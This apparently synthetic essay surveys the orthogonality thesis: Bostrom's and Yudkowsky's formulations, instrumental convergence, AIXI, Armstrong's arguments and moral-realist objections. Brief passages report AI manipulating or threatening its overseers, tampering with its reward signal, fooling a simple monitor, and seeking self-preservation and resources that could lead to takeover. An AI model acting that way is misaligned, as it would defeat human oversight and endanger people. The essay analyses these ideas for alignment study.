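# The orthogonality thesis: whether an agent's goals are independent of its capability

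## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It says, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable mind need not care about knowledge, kindness or anything else that people associate with wisdom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point represents a possible agent, and an agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other.

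Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any person. Unless great intelligence brings good aims with it, somebody has to make sure that such a machine has good aims.

### Agents, goals and intelligence

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions according to where they are likely to lead. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, uses the chess program Stockfish as a simple example. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, though it changes its tactics as soon as a plan fails. Winning is its terminal goal (or "final goal"), the thing it pursues for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only if it helps Stockfish win, and Stockfish will give up its own queen if that wins the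 game.

Economists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives about the simplest example, in which utility equals the number of paperclips in the universe. An agent with utility function U looks for the policy π with the highest expected utility, E[U | π].

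Suppose such an agent must choose between a plan that yields 1,000 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 20,000 and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has an expected yield of 2,000, so the agent takes it. The agent uses its utility function only to score the options. It relies on search and fact-finding to think of the gamble and judge its odds correctly. An agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible could do the same research and then choose the certain plan.

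"Intelligence" here means roughly this kind of search and fact-finding. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To show how little this requires, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to escape a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly around his preference and so count as intelligent in the sense the thesis needs.

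The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the case for AI risk relies on an ambiguity between this instrumental intelligence and a broader general intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument still holds when its concepts are examined carefully.

A bounded agent has limited computation, memory and foresight, so it has to rely on shortcuts such as habits and rough categories. All real agents are bounded, whereas an agent with unlimited computing power could trace the consequences of every policy open to it.

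The standard illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent machine whose only terminal goal is for there to be more paperclips. Bostrom mentions it alongside machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever. Such a machine may understand human beings very well, including why they find paperclips a poor thing to live for. Miller and colleagues ask what a person could say to a paperclip maximiser that was about to take them apart for their atoms. Pointing out a mistake in its arithmetic might help, but appealing to the value of human life would not, unless the person also gave a reason why sparing them would lead to more paperclips.

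### Bostrom's wording and its exceptions

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." He then restates the point with two important hedges, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal".

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, and Bostrom grants several. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because they take memory. For a goal to belong to an agent, rather than merely be stored in its memory, the goal may also have to connect with the agent's decision-making processes, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that could alter itself and badly wanted to be stupid would probably soon make itself so, however intelligent it was at the start.

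Limits on memory and processing rule out agents with low intelligence and complex goals, but not the ones that worry people, which have high intelligence and simple or strange goals. A mind that wants to be stupid is a harder case for the thesis, because its goal affects its intelligence over time. This case is extreme, but it raises the question of whether less contrived goals also affect intelligence, perhaps more slowly. Much of the later argument about efficiency and competition addresses that question.

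Miller and colleagues take the repeated "more or less" as a sign that Bostrom is describing what people should typically expect to be possible, rather than stating an infallible principle. That reading seems right. A single odd counterexample does not refute the thesis, though a large and interesting class of them would.

The words "in principle" limit the claim to which agents could exist. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a friendly or arbitrary goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action, though Bostrom thinks that view can support it.

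He does claim elsewhere in the paper that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with a human-like set of values. This is a separate conjecture about engineering. Someone who thinks human-like values are the easier target can accept the orthogonality thesis without contradiction.

### The weak form, the strong form and the selection claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, splits the idea into two claims of different strength. Both concern tractable goals, meaning goals that an agent could feasibly work out how to serve. This excludes making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, because nobody could work out how to do that, however much they were paid. It also excludes making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because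 that goal contradicts itself. Yudkowsky also sets aside goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

For the goals that remain, the weak form is that "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". This requires only one such design, so many others may be unable to hold the goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework that design to care about creating huge diamonds out in the world. This doesn't refute the weak form, since some other design might be able to hold that goal.

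The strong form adds that the agent need not be complicated, inefficient or damaged in any way. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". To explain this, he imagines a strange alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many paperclips while still meeting their other needs, such as eating. According to the strong form, an equally capable agent that makes paperclips because it wants them can be at least as good at the job as people who do it for money.

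A person could accept the weak form and reject the strong one. They might think a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only goal, but that it would have a peculiar blind spot or need twice as much computing power as one with a more natural goal.

Yudkowsky states what would refute the strong form. Suppose that any mind clever enough to manage a galaxy would notice that paperclips are pointless, and that a terminal paperclip maximiser could carry on only with a defect that kept it from noticing. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect and could become far more intelligent. The strong form would then be false. Yudkowsky means the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition, so its defenders may not treat the difficulty of staying devoted to paperclips, or of building successors with the same devotion, as part of the difficulty of the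 goal itself. If those problems are especially hard for some goals and not for others, that counts against orthogonality.

The selection claim is that real training would produce agents with arbitrary goals, and that these agents would last through self-modification and competition with other agents. Neither form of the thesis includes this prediction. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) makes the same distinction under other names in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The writer fully concedes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such goals remain a plausible endpoint after realistic training, selection and competition. Here lumpenspace follows the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that the drive towards more intelligence wins out over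 other goals.

Evidence about one of these claims is often weak evidence about the others. The weak form could be true and the selection claim false, because developers never train such agents or because rivals outgrow them. The strong form is closer to the selection claim, since an agent whose goal puts it at no disadvantage is less likely to lose to competitors, but it doesn't settle what anyone will build. The selection claim might also be true even if the strong form is false, because an agent whose goal puts it at a slight disadvantage could get a head start, defeat its rivals and never face serious competition again. lumpenspace considers this possibility the other side's strongest argument.

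Miller and colleagues use the terms "strong" and "weak" orthogonality thesis differently. Their strong thesis is that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They draw this distinction because their counterexamples all depend on the agent's surroundings. They accept the thesis in full for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, but they expect an AI facing many rivals of comparable strength to give up almost all of its original utility function in favour of one that wins better treatment from its peers.

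An agent that did this would refute their strong thesis but not Yudkowsky's, because a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its own goal when the rewrite will lead to more paperclips has correctly judged how to serve its original goal. From here on, "weak form" and "strong form" are used only in Yudkowsky's sense.

### The thesis in arguments about AI risk

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be well-meaning. This counters a reply that people who worry about superintelligence often hear, that a machine much more intelligent than humans would surely be wiser and kinder as well. Bostrom concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence will have scientific curiosity, concern for others or a taste for simple pleasures.

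The thesis also counts against a pessimistic view, though writers on both sides mention this less often. Yudkowsky contrasts orthogonality with "inevitabilist" views, one of which is that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers do. If that were true, nobody could build a benevolent machine. On his account, the thesis supports both the claim that people can build a nice AI and the claim that, if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice instead.

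The argument that an agent with a strange goal would be dangerous also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. Miller and colleagues compare this to guessing that a stranger would like to be healthy and rich. We can guess this without knowing what the stranger cares about, because health and money help with almost anything. Bostrom lists five such means for artificial agents: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He adds that these are not always useful or available. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken the resources. His example of a creature that stops needing intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own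 brain after settling on a rock. Still, even an agent with a modest goal may seek more and more resources. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

Together, the two theses support the conclusion that if a superintelligence has goals that leave out human welfare, it will often have reason to take things that humans need. They do not establish that it will have such goals, which MIRI argues on other grounds. In MIRI's view, solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing goals, so a superintelligence will very probably pursue some. MIRI also argues that developers train their systems without designing the inner workings, and that training tends to instil proxies for the intended target, much as natural selection gave humans a liking for sweet and fatty food but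 no direct concern with spreading their genes. MIRI adds that the resulting machine would be able to defeat humanity. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

Very little of this comes from the orthogonality thesis, which mainly adds the point that docility and agreement about goals "don't come for free with high capability levels". A reader who thinks current training methods work well could fully accept the thesis and still put the risk close to zero.

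MIRI also writes that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. Even if that is right, it does not by itself make disaster likely, because developers try to give an AI particular goals rather than choosing them at random. The chance of disaster depends on how far, and in what ways, the AI's actual goals differ from the intended ones.

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022, posting as Arepo) complains that people in effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards AI safety among other causes, keep losing sight of this gap. Cooper describes the confusion as a motte and bailey, in which people advance a strong claim but retreat to a more defensible one when challenged. The defensible claim is that almost any pairing of motives with high intelligence is theoretically possible. A stronger claim is that there is a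 substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and motives have almost no relationship, so a friendly AI would be a fluke. Cooper says arguments for the first claim have virtually no bearing on the other two.

The name is partly to blame, because statisticians commonly use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the outermost claim. Cooper also criticises the wording of the other early paper on the subject, Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. He probably means that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader can easily take him to mean that all pairings are about equally likely.

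Cooper ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both polls are weak evidence. Some respondents to the first may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and an early comment on the second may have steered people away from the statistical answer. Cooper estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it.

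Defenders of the thesis replied in the comments below the essay. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the real orthogonality thesis is the mound, and that it is one small ingredient in the case for worrying about AI. Others include instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Byrnes could not recall anyone treating the thesis as the whole reason for concern. Another commenter cited a passage in which Yudkowsky, writing to the economist Bryan Caplan, put orthogonality first in a four-step argument that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky immediately went on to give further reasons why the problem might be hard to solve.

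Byrnes is probably right about specialists, and Cooper is probably right about at least some of their readers. In a comment on the essay, one reader said that until then they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

Cooper goes further and concludes that the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has "almost no practical relevance". The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a similar complaint more bluntly, calling the thesis trivial, false or meaningless. The post *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* responds with the example of Yudkowsky. Before he became the thesis's best-known advocate, he ran an organisation that meant to build a superintelligence, and he wrote that it should go ahead because the machine would work out the meaning of life and then achieve it. He gave up the plan partly because of his thinking about orthogonality.

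## What are the arguments that any goal can go with any level of intelligence?

Yudkowsky's early plan assumed that a machine that worked out the meaning of life would then pursue it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the general form of that idea in the eighteenth century, and his reasons are the oldest argument for the orthogonality thesis.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason has two uses, tracing relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and finding out what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total would not matter to him if he didn't care about anything that depended on it. Hume concludes that reason is "the slave of the passions".

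On this view, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent will stop wanting it when they learn that it doesn't. But a person who would let the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger may have made neither mistake.

As an argument for orthogonality, this becomes:

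1. Intelligence is skill at finding out facts and choosing means.
2. Facts and means alone never give an agent a new terminal goal or take away an old one.
3. So an agent can grow more intelligent and keep whatever terminal goals it had.

Philosophers still dispute the second premise. Even if it is true, the argument only answers the worry that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser's own knowledge would lead it to abandon its goal. Such an agent might still be impossible for some other reason. Hume's argument therefore supports the weak form without establishing it, and doesn't support the strong form.

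Hume helps to explain why people are tempted to think that goals depend on intelligence. He argued that some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A thoughtful person who acts kindly may therefore seem to be following their intelligence when they are following a desire they had all along.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate on their own. Suppose anyone who fully grasped that cruelty is wrong would feel some pull against it. An agent might still have other desires strong enough to override that pull. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

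The philosopher John Danaher weighs these replies in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He expects a staunch moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, to reject the first, arguing that moral beliefs are the most likely to override everything else. He finds the second harder to defeat. Developers would presumably want an AI to form true beliefs, but Bostrom only needs it to be possible for an agent to be very good at getting what it wants without true beliefs about morality. Danaher has trouble imagining the third case.

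The second reply seems the best. Bostrom notes that the third helps only if somebody could give the alien system any goal they liked, but that is the point in dispute. Cooper complains in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that Bostrom's supporting arguments all take the form "one could believe X", where X would favour the thesis. A critic can still reject X.

Bostrom also argues that people's intuitions about intelligent minds come from a very narrow sample. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist, however different the two people seem. Evolved creatures tend to care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least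 one of them has a given property has that many chances to be true.

This argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a clever machine would find paperclips boring, but it is weak as a positive argument, and Yudkowsky grants that it would apply equally to any property of a mind. A huge number of candidates doesn't help if something rules them all out. For example, there are 2^1,000,000 computer programs a million bits long, and none of them can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Cooper adds that the narrow sample could also count against the argument, because if every intelligent mind so far has come from evolution, perhaps only evolution or a close imitation of it can produce one.

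### The payment argument

A more direct argument concerns what a paperclip maximiser would have to work out. It starts from Yudkowsky's example of an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip.

1. For a large enough payment, a capable planner could work out how to make a great many paperclips.
2. To do so, it must estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and search for a plan with a high yield.
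3. Neither task depends on why the planner wants the answer.
4. So an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can plan for them at least as well as one that wants the money.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate this in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that for every mind that could produce tiny titanium cubes efficiently in exchange for payment, there could be another with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system". A person who must sell titanium cubes to feed their family does not stop because cubes are dull, and a mind whose actions depend only on the number of cubes would have no reason to stop either.

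If the argument works, it establishes the strong form, because it shows that neither agent needs more resources than the other. One objection is that a paperclip maximiser has no curiosity, so it would neglect physics and fall behind agents that enjoy it. Yudkowsky replies that studying physics for a while would then be a better way of making paperclips, and that an agent as capable as the objector would notice this too. This reply is convincing as long as the agent can foresee the benefits of research as well as its critics can, but less so for research whose uses nobody foresees.

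The thought experiment leaves out another difference between the two agents. Over years of learning and redesign, the paid planner has to keep wanting money, or whatever it buys with the money, while the maximiser has to keep wanting paperclips. If some desires are harder to maintain than others, one agent will face a difficulty that the other doesn't, and by Yudkowsky's own rule that would count against the strong form. The payment argument gives good reason to think that planning for paperclips at a given moment is no harder for an agent that wants them than for one that is paid, but it does not show that the desire for paperclips is as easy to maintain as the desire for money.

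### Changing only the scores

The claim that planning does not depend on motive is easiest to check in a machine that has a separate part for each. One part predicts what each action would lead to. Another, the utility function, scores the possible outcomes, and a third picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the predicted probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the outcome's score.

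Suppose such a machine runs a metalworks for a year and has three options.

| Action | Predicted result | Expected paperclips | Expected hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the wire line | 10 million paperclips for certain | 10 million | 0 |
| Run the frame line | 2,000 beds for certain | 0 | 2,000 |
| Rebuild both lines, then run both | 75% chance of 16 million paperclips and 1,600 beds, 25% chance of nothing | 12 million | 1,200 |

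The machine rebuilds both lines if it scores outcomes by the number of paperclips, and runs the frame line if it scores them by the number of beds. It uses the same forecasts and the same rule for choosing in both cases.

Now suppose a better forecasting program gives the rebuild only a 50% chance of working. The expected yield of rebuilding falls to 8 million paperclips and 800 beds. The paperclip machine switches to the wire line, and the bed machine stays with the frame line. Better forecasting has changed the paperclip machine's plan without moving its goal any closer to making beds.

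The general argument assumes that a design of this kind can be highly intelligent and that its forecasting and search work equally well with any scoring function. It follows that for every scoring function there is an equally intelligent agent that pursues it. This implies the weak form of the thesis and, for agents of this design, the strong form too. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for an AI whose programmers specify its utility function.

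He also points out that humans and many possible AI designs, including neural networks and evolved programs, have no separate utility function that anyone could swap out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The metalworks example also assumes spare computing power, since both machines forecast paperclips and beds although each has a use for only one of the two figures. A machine short of computing power would drop the forecast it didn't need, and its goal would then affect what it knows.

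### AIXI, the ideal case

The metalworks machine isn't intelligent, so the argument needs an intelligent agent of the same general kind. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It assumes only that some computer program could generate its world. It considers every such program, discards those that conflict with its observations so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. A program k bits long gets a weight of 2^−k, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI then calculates the total reward that each course of action would bring under each program, averages the results using the weights, and takes the first step of the best course. It repeats the calculation after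 the next observation.

Armstrong's 2013 argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues rewards as well as possible and follows the same procedure whatever the rewards are for. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can turn that measurement into a reward signal, so in theory there is a supremely intelligent agent for any measurable goal. As an alternative, Armstrong imagines a vast computer outside the universe that calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside it.

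An agent rewarded for paperclips may care about the rewards and not the paperclips. Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or interfere with the reward signal directly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly address this problem by replacing the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Any such function is allowed if it is continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the function's value.

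Without that condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and waiting one more step always earns slightly more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. This exception to "any goal" is fairly harmless, because an agent can still earn 0.999 by acting at step 1,000. The limit that Yudkowsky sees in agents of this kind is more important, and it remains because the new function still scores only the agent's own record of what it did and saw.

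Armstrong's description of AIXI as the best possible agent also needs qualifying, because AIXI's success depends on the exact weights it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever, so it may never try anything else. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), prove that Pareto optimality, one standard test of AIXI's quality, is uninformative. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Across the environments that AIXI considers, every policy passes this test, including doing nothing. These results make AIXI a poorer model of perfect intelligence, but they do little to weaken the orthogonality thesis, because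 the problem comes from AIXI's starting beliefs and could affect an agent with any goal.

The biggest problem is that no computer can run AIXI, because no finite calculation gives its answers. Hutter's limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per cycle, and its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l. Even for programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is roughly 1.3 × 10^30. Hutter thinks a direct implementation could handle toy environments at best, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

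AIXI therefore avoids much of what makes thinking hard. In Hutter's example, AIXI needs very little information to learn to read messages encrypted with RSA, because the method, finding the prime factors of the public key, is short to describe. Finding those factors may take enormous computation, but the theory measures only how much experience an agent needs. Real agents also succeed partly because they start with knowledge of their surroundings. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

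### Armstrong's route to real machines

Armstrong knows that his ideal agents could never exist, so he uses one as a hypothetical designer. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has some goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the super-agent could succeed, then the machine it designed can exist, even though the super-agent itself is impossible.

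That "if" is a substantial assumption. A designer with unlimited resources would certainly find the best possible machine with goal G, but that machine might be mediocre. Similarly, a perfect engineer could design the fastest possible wooden aircraft, but this would not show that wooden aircraft can be as fast as metal ones.

Armstrong supports the step by listing what anyone who denies it must believe. For some goal G, the denier must believe that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue G. This implies that neither an unlimited designer nor a human society with a million years, huge resources and a powerful motive could build such an algorithm, and that no reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. It also implies that such a society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts the society itself as an algorithm. He finds all of this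 extraordinarily hard to believe, and he thinks the claim about a society's own efforts contradicts everything we know about human nature.

Armstrong's list is weaker than its length suggests because, as he says, the later claims all follow from the first. The case of the determined society does add something, because people do organise themselves to pursue ends that they have no personal interest in. But it depends on his informal definition of a goal, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A society that makes paperclips under threat fits this definition even if each of its members wants only to survive. The case is therefore better evidence that intelligence can serve any goal than that an intelligent agent can hold any goal for its own sake. The list also does not answer critics of the strong form, who can accept that a capable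 machine with goal G is possible and still think it would take more resources to run.

For human-level AI, Armstrong considers designs that people might build. A digital copy of a human brain would have human goals, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. To extend the range, he describes a machine in which one part coerces the other. The coerced part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. The other part, which can be quite simple, measures progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the AI when progress is poor.

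The combined machine would pursue any goal that the simple part can measure, which supports the weak form. It is poor evidence for the strong form because it needs extra machinery to do this. It would also become less reliable as the threatened part grew more intelligent, because that part would be better at finding ways to fool the simple part.

His proposal for superhuman AI is better. It connects an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI can ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and then choose the one that best serves G. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

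This argument has the same structure as the metalworks machine, with an oracle as the forecaster. It works only if the oracle answers honestly no matter who asks, and a critic might doubt that anything could become so good at prediction without goals of its own to direct what it learns. But if an honest oracle is possible, the weak form follows for every goal that a human-level AI can have, and asking questions seems to add little overhead. The oracle argument gives very good support to the claim that if an agent with a given goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. A commenter on an early draft of Armstrong's paper suggested calling this an "Upscalability thesis".

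### What is possible and what is easy to build

Yudkowsky also starts from idealised agents with unlimited computing power, whose formulas work for any utility function. Anyone who thinks every superintelligence must end up valuing all sapient life therefore has to believe that the shortcuts needed to run such an agent on real hardware will work for that goal but fail for the goal of making paperclips. Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this.

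This is a fair reply to people who think kindness is inevitable. It is weaker support for the strong form, because shortcuts exploit features of particular problems. Two goals might each take 10^30 steps by exhaustive search, while the best shortcut takes a thousand steps for one and a million for the other. This gap would count against the strong form only if an agent working for pay could avoid it by using a shortcut unavailable to an agent that wants the goal for its own sake.

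The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised a similar possibility. According to Yudkowsky, who is not certain he is quoting him correctly, Christiano gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain tractable goals can remain stable in powerful bounded agents that reflect on themselves. Perhaps an agent that retrains parts of itself can properly check those parts' work only against goals that depend directly on its sense data. Human-friendly goals might then be among the unstable ones, so the failure of orthogonality would not make anyone safer.

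None of these arguments shows that agents with different goals would be equally easy to build. Armstrong accepts that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Orthogonality* that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung offers what he calls tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's machine learning, especially reinforcement learning.

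*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways in which intelligence and goals could go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI with human-compatible motives, and they may succeed if such motives are not much harder to produce than others. Copying evolved brains might also be the most practical route to advanced AI, in which case the results would resemble the originals. Both possibilities are compatible with even the strong form of the thesis.

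## Would a sufficiently intelligent agent discover what is worth wanting?

Hume and Armstrong both treat knowledge as something an agent uses to get what it already wants. Critics of the orthogonality thesis often reply that some knowledge concerns what is worth wanting in the first place. A mind that understood everything else would understand this too, and would stop making paperclips. The objection has three steps:

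1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever any particular agent happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move the agent to act on them, even against its existing goals.

The objection requires that moral truths exist, that intelligence reveals them, and that knowing them motivates the agent to act on them. If there are no moral truths, the agent has nothing to discover. If they exist but intelligence doesn't reveal them, the agent won't learn them. And if an agent can know them without caring about them, a paperclip maximiser could know that it is wrong to kill people for their atoms and do it anyway. Häggström calls this combination of requirements "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He had already tested the orthogonality thesis against moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

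The online post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a more modest claim, that superintelligent agents would probably be moral. It disputes Armstrong's version of the thesis and the strong form, but concedes that its argument does not refute the weak form. A commenter replied that each step describes a tendency, which might be slight. A machine just capable enough to overpower humanity might be far less intelligent than one that had worked out ethics.

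### Are there moral truths to find?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. If they are right, "slavery is wrong" can be true in the same way as "the cat is black". Non-cognitivists think moral claims have a different purpose, such as expressing disapproval. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think those facts don't exist, so the claims are never true.

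This definition is not enough to support the objection, because some moral truths might depend on what human beings are like. One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* thinks that morality is real but specific to each species, because it consists of what a social animal needs to live with its own kind. An artificial mind could agree with this and still have no more reason to follow human morality than a person has to follow the morality of naked mole rats.

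For an intelligent agent to discover what is worth wanting, moral truths would have to be more like those of mathematics, which are the same for everyone. If they are, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, though the AI would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted that. The result might be terrible for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a universe in which only pleasure matters, where a perfectly moral superintelligence would convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed exempting the Milky Way from this conversion.

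Evolution gives some reason to doubt that humans have found any independent moral truths. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if natural selection shaped our moral beliefs, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched such truths. Some moral realists answer that evolution also shaped the brains that do abstract physics and mathematics, and people trust those results. This is a good reply to the claim that evolved creatures can't have moral knowledge, but it leaves open whether greater intelligence reliably brings more of it.

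### Does moral knowledge motivate?

Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be a good person, so someone who lacked these could make the judgement and have no motivation to act on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the dispute with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists say she would stop because motivation is part of moral judgement itself. Externalists say she wanted to do the right thing all along and has changed her mind about what it is.

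Externalists also point to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that some people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are real examples. They reason about moral questions at a normal level and reach ordinary conclusions, but often fail to act on those conclusions and lack the usual bodily response to emotional images. Her critics reply that these patients may not fully grasp moral concepts, or may have some motivation to act on their judgements.

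Even if internalism is true, most versions of it are too weak to support the objection, because they allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation. Bostrom's reply about overriding desires requires only that possibility. The philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the stronger view that moral knowledge overrides every other desire, but almost all contemporary philosophers reject it.

Many internalists also say that moral judgements are guaranteed to motivate a person only under some condition, such as that the person is practically rational. The objector can then say that people ignore their moral judgements out of weakness of will, which a superintelligence would not have. But this kind of rationality includes caring about what one judges right, so an agent might plan superbly and still lack it.

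Dung raises a further difficulty for even the strongest internalism. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers, say that killing is wrong, and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, perhaps because it was only using the word "wrong" as other people use it, but the machine would still have killed everyone.

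An objector could answer that the machine has missed a truth and is therefore less than fully intelligent. Some philosophers think that a person who is not moved by a moral demand has failed to see the situation properly. But the objector must explain why a superintelligence would acquire this deeper kind of insight. Without it, the machine can still predict what people will call wrong and how they will react, which is all its plans require.

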